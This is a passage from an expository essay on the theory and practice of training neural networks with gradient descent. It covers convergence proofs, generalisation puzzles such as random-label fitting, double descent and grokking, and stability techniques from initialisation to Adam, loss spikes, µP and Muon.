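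According to the theory review *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026), such guarantees apply to networks with far more parameters than training examples. Large language models don't fit this description. GPT-3, for example, had 175 billion parameters, fewer than the number of tokens it trained on.

The proof also leaves out feature learning, the process by which hidden units come to respond to useful patterns, such as edges in an image, during ordinary training. In the NTK limit, the hidden units keep almost the same responses they had at random initialisation, and training only finds a good way to combine them. Lavie and colleagues note that practical networks often operate far from this limit, and that learning features can greatly reduce the data a network needs. The proof therefore shows that gradient descent can train a non-linear network perfectly,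 but under conditions that exclude much of what makes large networks capable.

### The mean-field limit

Dividing the output by m instead of √m reduces each weight's effect to about 1/m, so all m weights have to move by c to change the output by c, however wide the network is. The units can therefore learn new features even at infinite width. Theorists call this the mean-field limit and describe the network by the distribution of its units' parameters.

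Describing a network by the distribution of its units' weights makes a difficult loss landscape bowl-shaped. Suppose the target is |x|. Two ReLU units with weights 1 and −1 add up to it exactly, and so do two units with weights −1 and 1. Halfway between these settings, both weights are 0 and the network outputs 0 for every x, so a bad setting lies between two perfect ones. But the two networks have the same distribution, with half the units at 1 and half at −1, so mixing their distributions changes nothing. In general, mixing two distributions mixes the networks' outputs in the same proportions. If the loss is bowl-shaped as a function of the output, as squared error is, it is therefore also bowl-shaped as a function of the distribution.

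Gradient descent moves units gradually, so a proof must also show that it does not stall before reaching the best distribution. In *A Mean-Field Theory of Transformers*, Liu and Herty (2026) show this for one attention layer, the component of a transformer that lets each token draw on information from the others. They add random noise to the parameters to keep the distribution spread out, and show that training approaches the best distribution exponentially fast from any start. The guarantee requires a condition on how easily the noise spreads the parameters. A strong enough penalty on large weights satisfies this condition but also changes which setting counts as best. Huang and Deng point out that such noise differs in structure from the noise of SGD, which depends on the data and is stronger in some directions than in others.

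The theorem assumes infinitely many attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer, so it holds only approximately for a finite layer. Depth is a more serious obstacle, because when one layer feeds another, the output is no longer a simple mixture and the loss is no longer bowl-shaped. Mean-field theory accounts for feature learning, but its strongest guarantees cover networks with only one such layer, and practical language models have many.

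### Low-loss paths between solutions

Experiments have tested networks that the proofs do not cover. If runs from different random starts ended in separate valleys, every path between the trained networks would pass through higher loss. The loss does usually rise along a straight line between two trained networks, but in 2018 two groups, one led by Timur Garipov and the other by Felix Draxler, found curved paths along which it stays low, a property called mode connectivity. *Model Merging* (2026) describes Draxler's paths as essentially flat in both training and test loss.

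Spare units can create such paths. Suppose the |x| network gets a third unit and adjustable output weights. The third unit starts with output weight 0, so its input weight can change to 1 without affecting the network's output. Its output weight then rises while the first unit's falls by the same amount, which also leaves the output unchanged. Once the first unit's output weight reaches 0, its input weight can change to −1, and the second unit's output weight can be transferred to it in the same way. The second unit's input weight can then change to 1, and the third unit's output weight can be transferred to it. The first two units have now swapped roles, and the loss has stayed at zero throughout.

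Much of the apparent separation between solutions may come from this kind of relabelling. According to Huang and Deng, Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that matching up the hidden units of two networks would produce a straight low-loss path between them. Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues largely confirmed this for independent SGD runs, finding almost no rise in loss along the path.

Quynh Nguyen proved a related result for sufficiently over-parameterised deep networks with ReLU-like units. For any loss level, the settings with loss at or below that level form one connected region, so a path leads from any bad setting to better ones without going uphill. Gradient descent does not necessarily find this path. The stalled ReLU unit from earlier, at w = −1, b = −1, also has such a path. Along the straight line to w = 1, b = −1.5, its loss stays at 17 for a while and then falls to about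 14.6. Gradient descent cannot follow this line because the loss is flat at the start.

The experiments are also a limited test of Cotra's worry because they only connect solutions that SGD has already found. They show that different runs end in much the same region, but the solutions could be just as well connected if the network had far better settings elsewhere that SGD never reached. Mode connectivity is therefore good evidence against the idea that each run gets stuck in a different random place, but weak evidence that training finds the best setting.

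### Bad minima that provably exist

Large non-linear networks do have bad local minima, and one kind is easy to construct. In a ReLU network of any width, the biases of one hidden layer can be so negative that every unit in it outputs 0 for every training example. If no connections bypass that layer, the network gives the same output for all examples. If the later biases make this output equal the average target, no small change to the parameters can lower the squared loss, because the layer still outputs 0 after any such change and the average is the best constant output. With the earlier targets of 3 and 5, the output is 4 and the loss is stuck at 1, although other settings fit both targets exactly.

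A wide network has infinitely many such bad local minima, but what matters for training is the chance of ending up in one. If each of 100 units has a one-in-ten chance of starting dead, all 100 start dead with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. We can multiply the probabilities because random initialisation draws the units independently, unlike the curvatures at a saddle. Large steps can still kill units later in training, but many units must fail together for a whole wide layer to die.

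Bad minima can also occur without dead units. *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) cites proofs of bad minima in two-layer and deep ReLU networks, and in wide networks with smooth activations, which need not have a flat region. Width by itself therefore does not rule out bad minima.

Widening a network can give gradient descent a way out of a local minimum. A wider network can copy any setting of a narrower one by splitting a hidden unit into two identical units, each with half the original output weight. The network's output stays the same, and if all the slopes were zero before the split, they are still zero after it. But the two copies can now take different weights, which may lower the loss. Huang and Deng describe how local minima of narrow networks can become saddles or flat valleys of wider ones in this way.

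Gradient descent can also succeed when bad minima remain. *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn* (2026) describes a proof by Du and colleagues that gradient descent recovers the correct weights of certain convolutional ReLU networks in polynomial time, even though bad minima may exist. The existence of bad minima is therefore a poor guide to how often training gets stuck in them. Forecasters need to know where training ends up from ordinary starting values, which theorists can so far determine only for simplified models.

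### How far the proofs reach for transformers

Current language models are transformers, which alternate attention layers with ordinary layers, often dozens of times. *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn* surveys earlier work and finds that most optimisation theory for transformers deals with a single layer. The strongest results for deep transformers apply only near a good starting point.

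Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues prove in *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (2026) that gradient descent with infinitely small steps reaches a global minimum if the initial loss is small enough and the NTK at the start has no zero eigenvalues. They show that the NTK condition holds for many kinds of input, including randomly drawn sets of distinct tokens. The condition on the initial loss is harder to meet. A language model that starts by giving 50,000 possible tokens equal probability has a loss of 10.8, far above what training achieves.

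Liu and Herty prove a similar theorem, and their proof shows why the initial loss matters. While the kernel's eigenvalues stay well above zero, the loss falls exponentially, which limits the total distance the parameters can travel. If the initial loss is small, that distance is too short for the eigenvalues to fall close to zero. The proof therefore relies on the parameters staying near their starting values, whereas the mean-field setting allows large movements and feature learning.

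| Network | What theorists have proved about training |
|---|---|
| One attention layer with infinitely many heads and added noise | It approaches the best setting of a penalised loss from any start, if the noise condition holds |
| Infinitely deep and wide transformer, infinitely small steps | It reaches a best setting if the initial loss is small enough |
| Deep linear network, SGD on a penalised loss | It approaches settings with zero slope |
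| Deep transformer of practical size, random start, SGD or Adam | No comparable guarantee |

Nguegnang, Bah and colleagues (2026) proved the result for deep linear networks in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks*. They believe theirs is the first proof that SGD converges with certainty in such networks, but the case without a penalty on large weights is still open. So theorists are still working out how batch noise behaves in networks that can compute only linear functions, while companies train transformers with hundreds of billions of parameters.

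The common explanations of why training works are partly conjecture. Lavie and colleagues write that researchers believe bad minima are rare in high dimensions, and conjecture that good ones form large connected regions. They also observe that networks often succeed when they don't meet the conditions of the proofs, so a missing guarantee is not a sign that training will get stuck. Liu and Herty consider it an open problem whether deep transformers in their limit always reach the best setting or whether stacking layers can create bad local minima. Until someone settles this, the main reason to expect gradient descent not to get stuck in a larger transformer is that it has successfully trained the existing ones.

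## Why the solutions found often work on new data

Even if training never gets stuck, the resulting network can be useless, because a perfect fit to the training data can be wrong at every other input, as the curves through the two data points showed earlier. Large networks can represent many such fits. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) proves that a ReLU network with one hidden layer needs only 2n + d weights to give any chosen outputs on n examples with d inputs each. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, that comes to about 102,000 weights. The networks in the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments had more than a million.

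### Perfect scores on random labels

Zhang and colleagues tested whether ordinary training would reach a setting that only stores the answers. They gave each training image a random label, so a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck" throughout training. They kept the network, the optimiser and the optimiser's settings the same. The table shows accuracy after training without the usual measures against memorisation.

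| Network and data | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (convolutional), CIFAR-10 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (convolutional), CIFAR-10 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three fully connected hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 99.53% | 59.80% | 95.20% | 0.11% |

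The networks trained on random labels did no better on new images than guessing, which would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. Yet their training went almost as smoothly as training on the correct labels and took only a small constant factor longer. The networks could even fit images made of random noise, and the loss began to fall sooner on these than on real photographs with random labels.

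When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and test accuracy fell steadily as the random share grew. This suggests that some settings fit correctly labelled data but are useless on new data. Suppose we added the 10,000 test images to the training set with random labels. A network that fitted all 60,000 images would score perfectly on the original training images but only about 10% on the test images. Ordinary training on the true labels could in principle end at that setting, but it ends at a much better one.

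Statisticians traditionally attributed good performance on new data to limits on what a model can fit. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this account fails here. If training could reach only simple functions, the networks would have had high training error on the random labels. Regularisation, such as randomly cropping images or penalising large weights, explains only part of the performance. Removing all of it from the ImageNet network lowered test accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, which is still hundreds of times better than guessing.

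Zhang and colleagues conclude that what makes optimisation easy must differ from what makes the result work on new data, since optimisation was also easy on random labels. The reasons gradient descent rarely gets stuck therefore don't explain why trained networks are capable. The table shows that architecture affects which perfect fit training finds. The Inception network and the fully connected network have similar numbers of weights and both score perfectly on the training data, but Inception gets 86% of new images right and the fully connected network gets 52%.

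### Where gradient descent ends up among perfect fits

Gradient descent favors some perfect fits over others. We can see this in the line wx + b if we keep only one of its data points, where input 1 should give 3. Every setting with w + b = 3 then fits perfectly, including w = 3, b = 0 and w = 103, b = −100. At input 2, these two settings give 6 and 106, while the original line gives 5.

Suppose training starts at w = 0, b = 0. Because the input is 1, the slopes for w and b are always equal, so each step changes both by the same amount and training ends at w = b = 1.5. Every other perfect fit has the form w = 1.5 + c, b = 1.5 − c, and its squared size w² + b² is 4.5 + 2c². Gradient descent has therefore reached the smallest perfect fit, called the minimum-norm solution, although the loss doesn't penalize large weights. At input 2 this fit gives 4.5, which is wrong but not wildly so.

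The argument extends to linear models with any number of weights. Each SGD step adds multiples of the batch's inputs to the weights, so weights that start at zero are always a linear combination of the training inputs. If no example's inputs are a linear combination of the others', only one such set of weights fits every example exactly, and it is the smallest that does. Theorists call an optimiser's tendency to favour some solutions over others its implicit bias.

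The outcome also depends on the starting point and the architecture. The same training started from w = 0.5, b = −0.5 ends at w = 2, b = 1, which is the original line. If the network computes wx + 10b, it can represent all the same lines, but training from zero ends at w ≈ 0.03, b ≈ 0.30 and gives 3.03 at input 2. Changing b now moves the output ten times as much as before, so the smallest fit relies almost entirely on b.

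A small norm, meaning small weights overall, is not a reliable sign of a good model. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a minimum-norm method and got 1.2% of the test digits wrong. When they passed the images through a filter that picks out edges and textures before fitting, the error halved to 0.6%, even though the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390.

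Lavie and colleagues describe it as a hypothesis that SGD tends towards simpler perfect fits in deep networks. One version of the hypothesis is that SGD favours flat minima, around which the loss stays low over a wide region. According to Huang and Deng, batch noise dislodges the parameters from sharp minima more easily than from flat ones. A model at a flat minimum also tolerates small errors in its weights, which may mean that it has learned something simpler. However, flatness is hard to measure because rescaling the weights can change it without changing the function the network computes. For example, a ReLU unit with input weight 1 and output weight 1 computes the same function as one with weights 10 and 0.1, but in the second case the loss curves 100 times more sharply along the output weight.

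### When most perfect fits are already simple

SGD may not need a special tendency towards simple functions if they already take up most of the low-loss region. Consider a unit that outputs "yes" when wx + b is positive and "no" otherwise, with w and b drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. For the inputs −1, 0 and 1, half of all settings give the same output three times. The other half switch once, as in "yes, yes, no", and none give "yes, no, yes". If the training data require a "yes" for −1 and 0, two thirds of the settings that fit also output "yes" for 1. The simpler pattern is more common because it covers more of the parameter space, even when no optimiser is involved.

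Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on real networks in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*. They used guess-and-check training, which uses no gradients, drawing random parameter settings until one classified every training example correctly. On new examples, the settings they found were about as accurate as those from SGD.

The experiment works only with very little training data. With two classes, there are 2ⁿ ways to label n examples, so on average a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of all settings produces a given labelling. That is about one in 1,000 for ten examples and one in 10¹⁵ for fifty. If the explanation is right, more settings than average should produce the real labels, but nobody could train a language model this way.

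In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2020), Chris Mingard and colleagues trained many networks with SGD and recorded how often each pattern of answers on a test set came up. They then estimated, rather than measured, how often the same pattern would come up if one sampled settings at random and kept those that fit the training data, which amounts to Bayesian sampling. The two probabilities were strongly correlated, and the remaining differences depended on details such as batch size and optimiser. The estimates relied on Gaussian processes, a mathematical approximation to very wide networks, and the tests used small benchmark problems.

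These experiments make it less likely that a peculiarity of SGD explains most of a network's success on new data. They are also consistent with the gap between the convolutional and fully connected networks, since a network's architecture affects how much of the parameter space each function takes up. But SGD and random sampling could give similar results on small problems and different results on large ones, particularly where a network has to learn features that random settings almost never contain. The two explanations also overlap, because a flat minimum is surrounded by many low-loss settings.

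### Double descent

According to classical statistics, as a model gains parameters, its error on new data first falls because it can represent the true pattern better, and then rises because it starts to fit random errors in the training data. In double descent, the error peaks around the interpolation threshold, where the model is just large enough to fit the training data perfectly, and then falls again as the model keeps growing.

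For linear regression, we can calculate the curve. Suppose we have 100 training examples with independent, normally distributed inputs, and the training outputs contain random errors with variance 1. With more than 100 weights, we use the minimum-norm fit. The table gives the average squared error that the random errors add to predictions on new data.

| Number of weights | Added error on new data |
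|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 100 | No finite average |
| 110 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

With 100 weights and 100 examples, only one setting fits the examples exactly, and its weights may have to be very large to reproduce every random error in the data. With 1,000 weights, many settings fit, and the one with the smallest weights overall spreads each error thinly over many weights.

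The table leaves out one drawback of the extra weights. With 1,000 inputs of equal size, 100 examples reveal on average only a tenth of the true rule, and the minimum-norm fit sets the rest to zero. Adding weights improves predictions overall only if the useful inputs have more influence than the others. Lavie and colleagues arrange this by fitting curves with polynomials scaled so that low-degree terms need smaller weights. Gradient descent then fits what it can with low-degree terms and uses high-degree ones mainly to absorb noise. Their error on new data depended heavily on the number of terms below the threshold, but any large enough number above it worked well.

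In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues measured the curve in neural networks. They trained image classifiers of increasing width on CIFAR-10 after corrupting 15% of the training labels. As width increased, the test error fell at first, rose to a peak near the width at which the networks could just fit the training set, and then fell again.

Double descent probably explains less about language models. GPT-3 and Cotra's short-horizon model both have fewer parameters than data points, so neither is far above the threshold the way a wide image classifier is. Language models are also usually trained on most of their text only once or a few times, so the loss on each new batch roughly measures performance on new text. Pure memorisation is therefore less of a concern than poor performance on tasks that differ from the training text.

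### Fractured representations

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that a network can give the right outputs and still be badly organised inside. The paper calls this a fractured entangled representation. A representation is fractured if the network handles one regularity, such as the symmetry of a face, with several separate mechanisms, and entangled if functions that should be independent interfere with each other. The opposite is a unified factored representation.

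Their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a former website where people bred pictures. A small network drew each picture by turning the coordinates of a pixel into its colour. Users picked their favourites from 15 pictures, and an evolutionary algorithm changed the weights and wiring of the networks behind them to produce the next 15. Nobody had to aim for a particular picture. Kumar and colleagues took the networks for a skull, a butterfly and an apple, and converted each into an equivalent network with ordinary layers. They then trained new copies of these layered networks, starting from random weights, to draw the same pictures. After 100,000 steps of gradient descent, the pictures the copies drew looked the same as the originals.

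The hidden units of the two networks behaved differently. In the bred skull network, symmetry appeared in early layers and persisted, but the trained copy did not represent the two sides as symmetric until its output. Changing one weight in the bred network could open the skull's mouth or close an eye, while in the trained copy such changes only distorted the picture. The disorder remained in networks made entirely of ReLUs, and also when the researchers changed weights in random combinations instead of one at a time.

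In the same experiments, all three training runs on the sparse wiring that evolution had produced for the skull stalled far from the target, even though the evolved weights match it exactly. The converted networks, which have denser layers, trained without difficulty.

This comparison does not show that the trained copies generalise worse, because training covered every pixel of the picture and left little new to predict. If the disorder does harm, the harm should appear when the network has to learn something else. Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested this in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* by retraining networks on one part of a picture, for example to open and close the skull's mouth, and measuring the damage to the rest. After 30 cycles, the bred skull was still intact and the trained copy had visibly degraded. The more spare units Lehman and Stanley added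 to the bred networks, the more those networks forgot.

Good organisation helps only with changes that suit it. When the new target was an X painted across one side of the skull, both kinds of network deteriorated. In a simpler test, Lehman and Stanley built networks by hand to compute |x| from two ReLU units, and these kept their symmetry during retraining only when the target slope changed in small steps.

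Other work suggests that gradient descent need not produce fracture. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, measured the share of weights they could alter slightly while a vision-language model still recognised the picture. After they removed redundant units, this share peaked at a particular depth for each picture and fell quickly in shallower and deeper networks. Human choices may also matter. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a version of Picbreeder in which AI models made the selections. This version produced a skull that was less fractured than those from SGD but lacked neat, separate controls for the mouth and eyes.

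Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the training loss instead. They added a second network that learns to compress the main network's hidden responses, and trained the main network to make those responses easier to compress. They tested this on a small transformer learning division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. In one run without the second network, the transformer reached 99% accuracy on its training problems in under 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on new problems stayed near zero for tens of thousands of steps and passed 99% only after about 79,000. Adding the second network cut the median number of steps by a factor of about 12.

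Such a delay between fitting the training data and succeeding on new data is called grokking. It is a problem for any simple account in which gradient descent goes straight to a general solution. Here gradient descent first reached a perfect fit that was useless on new problems, and took tens of thousands more steps to find a solution that worked on them. The run included weight decay, which steadily pushes the weights to be smaller and speeds up grokking, but Sheppard and colleagues note that grokking can also occur without it.

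### What to expect from larger networks

If the implicit bias of SGD is the main reason networks work on new data, larger networks will keep doing so only if that bias persists when size, learning rate and optimiser change. Two optimisers could then reach the same training loss but produce models of different ability. If instead simple functions make up most of the low-loss region, the optimiser should matter much less, and wider networks of the same design should keep generalising. Larger language models have done better on new tasks, which is consistent with both explanations.

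Neither account guarantees that solutions for transformative skills will also work on new data. Such skills may be complicated, and simpler functions that fit the training data but fail elsewhere could then take up more of the parameter space than functions that have the skill. More varied data would rule out these simpler functions. Cotra's formula would represent the need for such data as a larger K or α, so this problem falls under her worry that training could take too much computation, unless the data cannot be obtained at all.

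The fracture hypothesis predicts instead that the loss will keep falling as models grow, but weaknesses will remain wherever data are scarce or a model has to keep learning. Scientific research involves both scarce data and continued learning. Kumar and colleagues accept that enough examples might unify a fractured representation, but point out that few exist at the frontier of knowledge.

Outward behaviour is a weak test of whether a network has learned one general mechanism or several separate ones. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed on chickens, ducks and geese, which Kumar and colleagues take as a sign of separate counting mechanisms. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, but it may have acquired either one general mechanism or several that together covered more cases. To tell which, researchers would have to examine the mechanisms themselves or check whether a new skill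 learned in one context carries over to others. They could examine the mechanisms in the picture experiments because those networks were small enough to inspect unit by unit. Lehman and Stanley do not yet have a training method ready for frontier models.

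## What keeps training working as networks grow

Gradient descent has kept working on larger networks partly because researchers redesigned the networks to suit it. They had to because small changes at each layer compound in a deep network. If each layer of a 100-layer network multiplies the size of the signal by 0.9, the output has 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, of the input's size. If the factor is 1.1, the signal grows almost 14,000 times. The slopes that gradient descent follows shrink or grow in the same way, because the slope for a weight in the first layer includes the factors of all the later layers. When the slopes shrink this much, the first layers hardly learn, and when they grow this much, a single step can change those layers' weights far too much.

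### Keeping signals the right size

Initialisation, the choice of random starting weights, sets these factors at the start of training. A unit with 1,000 inputs adds up 1,000 products of a weight and an input. If the weights average zero and have variance 1, the sum is typically √1,000, or about 32, times as large as a single input, and ten such layers multiply the signal by about 10¹⁵. Weights with variance 1/1,000 keep the signal's size constant. ReLUs set about half of the values to zero, so Kaiming He and colleagues proposed a variance of 2/1,000 for them in 2015. Weights that are 10% too small give each layer a factor of 0.9 again.

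Normalisation controls the size of the signal throughout training by rescaling it inside the network. RMSNorm, a version common in language models, divides a list of values by the square root of their mean square. The values 3 and 4 become 0.85 and 1.13. If an earlier layer multiplies them by 0.9, giving 2.7 and 3.6, the result is the same.

Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, so the layer only has to learn a correction. If the earlier network, which multiplies its input by one weight per layer, has ten layers and all its weights start at 0, every slope is zero and training cannot start. With residual connections, each layer multiplies by 1 + w instead, so an input of 1 initially gives an output of 1. If the output should be 2, the squared error has a slope of −2 for every weight. One step with a learning rate of 0.01 raises the output to 1.22 and lowers the squared error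 from 1 to 0.61.

Later in 2015, He and colleagues reported that a plain 56-layer image classifier had a higher training error than a plain 20-layer one. The deeper network had settings at least as good as the shallower one's, because its extra layers could have passed their input on unchanged, but SGD did not find them. With residual connections, the deeper network had the lower error. The plain networks already used normalisation and careful initialisation, so He and colleagues doubted that vanishing signals were the cause. Whatever the cause, the optimisation error grew with the size of the network, and a change of architecture removed it without a change of optimiser.

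Theorists are still working out why the change helps so much. *Generalized Convexity and Smoothness via Conjugate Duality* (Qi, 2026) argues that residual connections, random initialisation and spare parameters all keep certain eigenvalues of the network within a moderate range, so that when the slopes are small, the loss is near its minimum. Experiments on six small datasets are consistent with this, but they are much smaller in scale than training a language model.

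### Why plain SGD trails Adam on language models

Plain SGD trains image classifiers well but usually makes much slower progress than Adam on language models. Researchers have proposed three main explanations.

One possible reason Adam trains language models better than SGD is noise in the gradients. Jingzhao Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that batch gradients in a language model have heavy tails, meaning that a few are far larger than the rest, while those in an image classifier are closer to a bell curve. One huge gradient can throw SGD off course, whereas Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. However, Frederik Kunstner and colleagues found in 2023 that Adam still outperformed SGD when every step used the whole training set, which removes the noise.

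Another possible explanation for Adam's advantage over SGD on language is that many words are rare. A word that makes up one in 10,000 tokens contributes very little to the average gradient, so SGD adjusts the parameters specific to it about 1,000 times more slowly than those of a word that makes up one in ten. Adam's division by gradient size cancels much of this difference. In 2024 Kunstner and colleagues gave image data a similarly uneven mix of classes, and SGD fell behind Adam on images too because it was slow to learn the rare classes.

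The last explanation is uneven curvature. Yushun Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2024 that curvature differs much more between the parts of a transformer than between the layers of a convolutional network. SGD uses one learning rate for the whole network, so the part with the highest curvature limits how fast the others can learn. This explanation overlaps with the one about rare words, because uneven word frequencies can make the curvature uneven.

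Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, showed that the gap between optimisers depends heavily on batch size. They trained a language model with 30 million parameters on 600 million tokens, using batches of 1 to 4,096 text sequences, and tuned SGD, Adam, Muon (a newer optimiser) and Adafactor (a memory-saving relative of Adam) separately at each batch size. All four did best with one sequence per step, where their losses were similar. The gap widened as the batches grew.

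Marek and colleagues also trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters. SGD without momentum, at one sequence per step, matched AdamW (Adam with a separate weight decay term) at 512 sequences per step. This comparison favoured SGD, because they tried four learning rates for it and used GPT-3's published settings for AdamW. On a model with 124 million parameters, where they tuned the learning rate for both, SGD did slightly worse.

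Adam's poor reputation at small batch sizes seems to come from people forgetting to adjust its β₂ setting. With β₂ = 0.95, a batch loses half its influence on Adam's average of squared gradients after about 14 steps. That is about 7,000 sequences at a batch size of 512, but only 14 at a batch size of one. Keeping the half-life at 7,000 sequences with one sequence per batch requires raising β₂ to about 0.9999, and Adam then trains well.

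Marek and colleagues suggest that large batches need better optimisers because they leave fewer steps, so each step has to be longer, and a gradient is reliable only near the current setting. Their result counts against noise as the main explanation, since a batch of one sequence has the noisiest gradient possible, and it fits the other two explanations better. With hundreds of times more steps on the same data, slow-moving parameters can travel further in total, provided the learning rate doesn't have to fall by the same factor.

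SGD can therefore find good settings for at least some language models. Adam's main advantage is that it finds them in fewer, larger steps, which matters a lot in practice because a large cluster may need batches of many millions of tokens to keep its chips busy.

### The edge of stability

The learning rate η also has an upper limit. In the two-parameter example from earlier, the steepest direction has a curvature of 6.85, and each step multiplies the error in that direction by 1 − 6.85η. If η is 0.3 instead of 0.1, this factor is −1.056, so every step overshoots the bottom of the bowl and lands almost 6% farther from it on the other side. Training is stable only while the curvature is below 2/η.

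Unlike the fixed curvature of a bowl, the curvature of a neural network's loss changes during training. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021 that under full-batch gradient descent, the curvature in the most sharply curved direction typically rises to about 2/η, where η is the step size, and then stays close to that value. They called this the edge of stability. The loss goes up and down from step to step but still falls over longer periods. The standard guarantee that the loss never rises assumes smaller steps, so training works outside the conditions of that theory.

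Overshooting can correct itself because it may push the parameters towards flatter regions. Gess and Heydecker (2026), in *Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, analyse this in a network with one hidden layer of n units. If the units are linear and the only training example has input 1 and target 0, the whole training run depends on the error μ and the curvature λ:

μ ← (1 − ηλ + η²μ²/n) × μ

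λ ← λ − (ημ²/n) × (4 − ηλ)

While μ is small, λ barely changes, and the error grows if ηλ is above 2. Once μ is large, the second rule reduces λ. The table shows a run that starts with ηλ = 2.5 and η²μ²/n = 0.001.

| Step | Loss, relative to the start | ηλ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 24 | 2.47 |
| 8 | 166 | 1.92 |
| 10 | 21 | 1.34 |
| 12 | 0.18 | 1.28 |

The loss rises to 166 times its starting value, but four steps later it is below where it began, and the curvature is low enough for training to stay stable.

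With random batches, whether such a loss spike happens depends on which examples are drawn. Suppose half of the examples multiply the error by −1.5 and the other half multiply it by 0.5. One of each shrinks the error to three quarters of its size, so the error tends to fall, but drawing several of the first kind in a row can still cause a spike. By Gess and Heydecker's formula, the chance that the loss rises a hundredfold is slightly under one in ten. Full-batch gradient descent would halve the error at every step and never spike. If the second kind multiplied the error by 0.8 instead, one of each would increase the error by 20%, and a large spike would be almost certain.

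Gess and Heydecker also prove that this network has almost no way to reach much flatter settings except through a spike, so spikes are useful in their model. But all the model's targets are zero, and its units are linear or, under special starting conditions, ReLUs. The proof does not show that a spike in a language model will turn out as well.

### Loss spikes in large runs

Companies that train large language models mostly treat spikes in the loss as faults. Google's 2022 report on PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, describes about 20 spikes at irregular intervals, even though Google was limiting the size of the gradients. Each time, the team went back to a copy of the model saved about 100 steps before the spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches of data, and the spike did not recur. The same batches caused no spike when the team fed them to a copy saved at a different point,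 so bad data alone did not explain the spikes. Meta trained OPT-175B, an open counterpart to GPT-3, in the same period. When its loss diverged, Meta lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier copy.

In 2023 Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues reproduced instabilities of this kind in small transformers by raising the learning rate. One instability came from attention scores, which a transformer computes by multiplying a "query" from one token with a "key" from another to set how much the first draws on the second. These scores can grow until training breaks down. Normalising the queries and keys prevented this in the small models, as it had in large ones. Researchers can thus look for some failures and test fixes using a tiny fraction of the compute a full run needs. *ZClip* (2025) notes that spikes also appear occasionally at widely used learning rates.

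Restarting from an earlier copy doesn't always solve the problem. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), spikes returned after restarts. DeepSeek linked them to extreme values in the model's mixture-of-experts layers, where a small component called a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The spikes stopped after DeepSeek changed the routing method and capped values inside the experts.

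### Carrying a learning rate from a small network to a large one

The best learning rate changes with the size of the network, and nobody can afford to repeat a frontier run with ten different values. Greg Yang and colleagues developed the maximal update parametrisation (µP), which lets developers choose the learning rate for a large network by testing values on a small one.

Suppose a unit adds up n inputs of size about 1, and one Adam step changes every weight by α. If each change has the same sign as its input, the unit's output changes by about nα. In a network 16 times as wide, the same α changes the output 16 times as much, which may make training unstable. For Adam, µP therefore makes the hidden layers' learning rate inversely proportional to width, so a rate of 0.004 at width 256 becomes 0.00025 at width 4,096. µP also adjusts the starting weights and the output layer so that every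 layer keeps learning features at any width, unlike in the NTK limit.

In 2022 Yang and colleagues tuned the training settings on a model with 40 million parameters, then used them to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took only 7% as much compute as the full training run.

Many developers now predict the best settings for a large run by fitting a formula to the best settings of smaller runs. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found the best settings for 12 combinations of model size and data and extrapolated to a model with 1.2 billion parameters. A full search at that size improved AdamW's loss by no more than 0.003 over the extrapolated settings. The method worked well, but the new model was only about twice the size of the largest one in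 the fit.

### How Muon changes the step

Adam treats a network's weights as a list of separate numbers. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats the weights of each layer as a matrix. Any matrix can be split into perpendicular directions, each with a strength called a singular value. For example, a gradient matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 0.98) lies almost entirely in one direction. The table shows what each method would subtract from the weights on its first step with this gradient, leaving out the learning rate and Muon's final rescaling.

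| Method | First row | Second row | Strength in the two directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | (1, 1) | (1, 0.98) | 1.99 and 0.01 |
| Adam | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 and 0 |
| Muon | (0.01, 1) | (1, −0.01) | 1 and 1 |

Adam evens out the four separate entries, which loses the weak direction entirely. Muon moves equally far in both directions, which helps if the weak direction contains something the network learns slowly and hurts if it contains only noise.

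For a weight matrix with n rows and m columns, the version in *DeepSeek-V4* works as follows:

1. Add the batch gradient G to the momentum: M ← μM + G.
2. Take μM + G and divide it by its overall size, so that no singular value is above 1. Call the result X.
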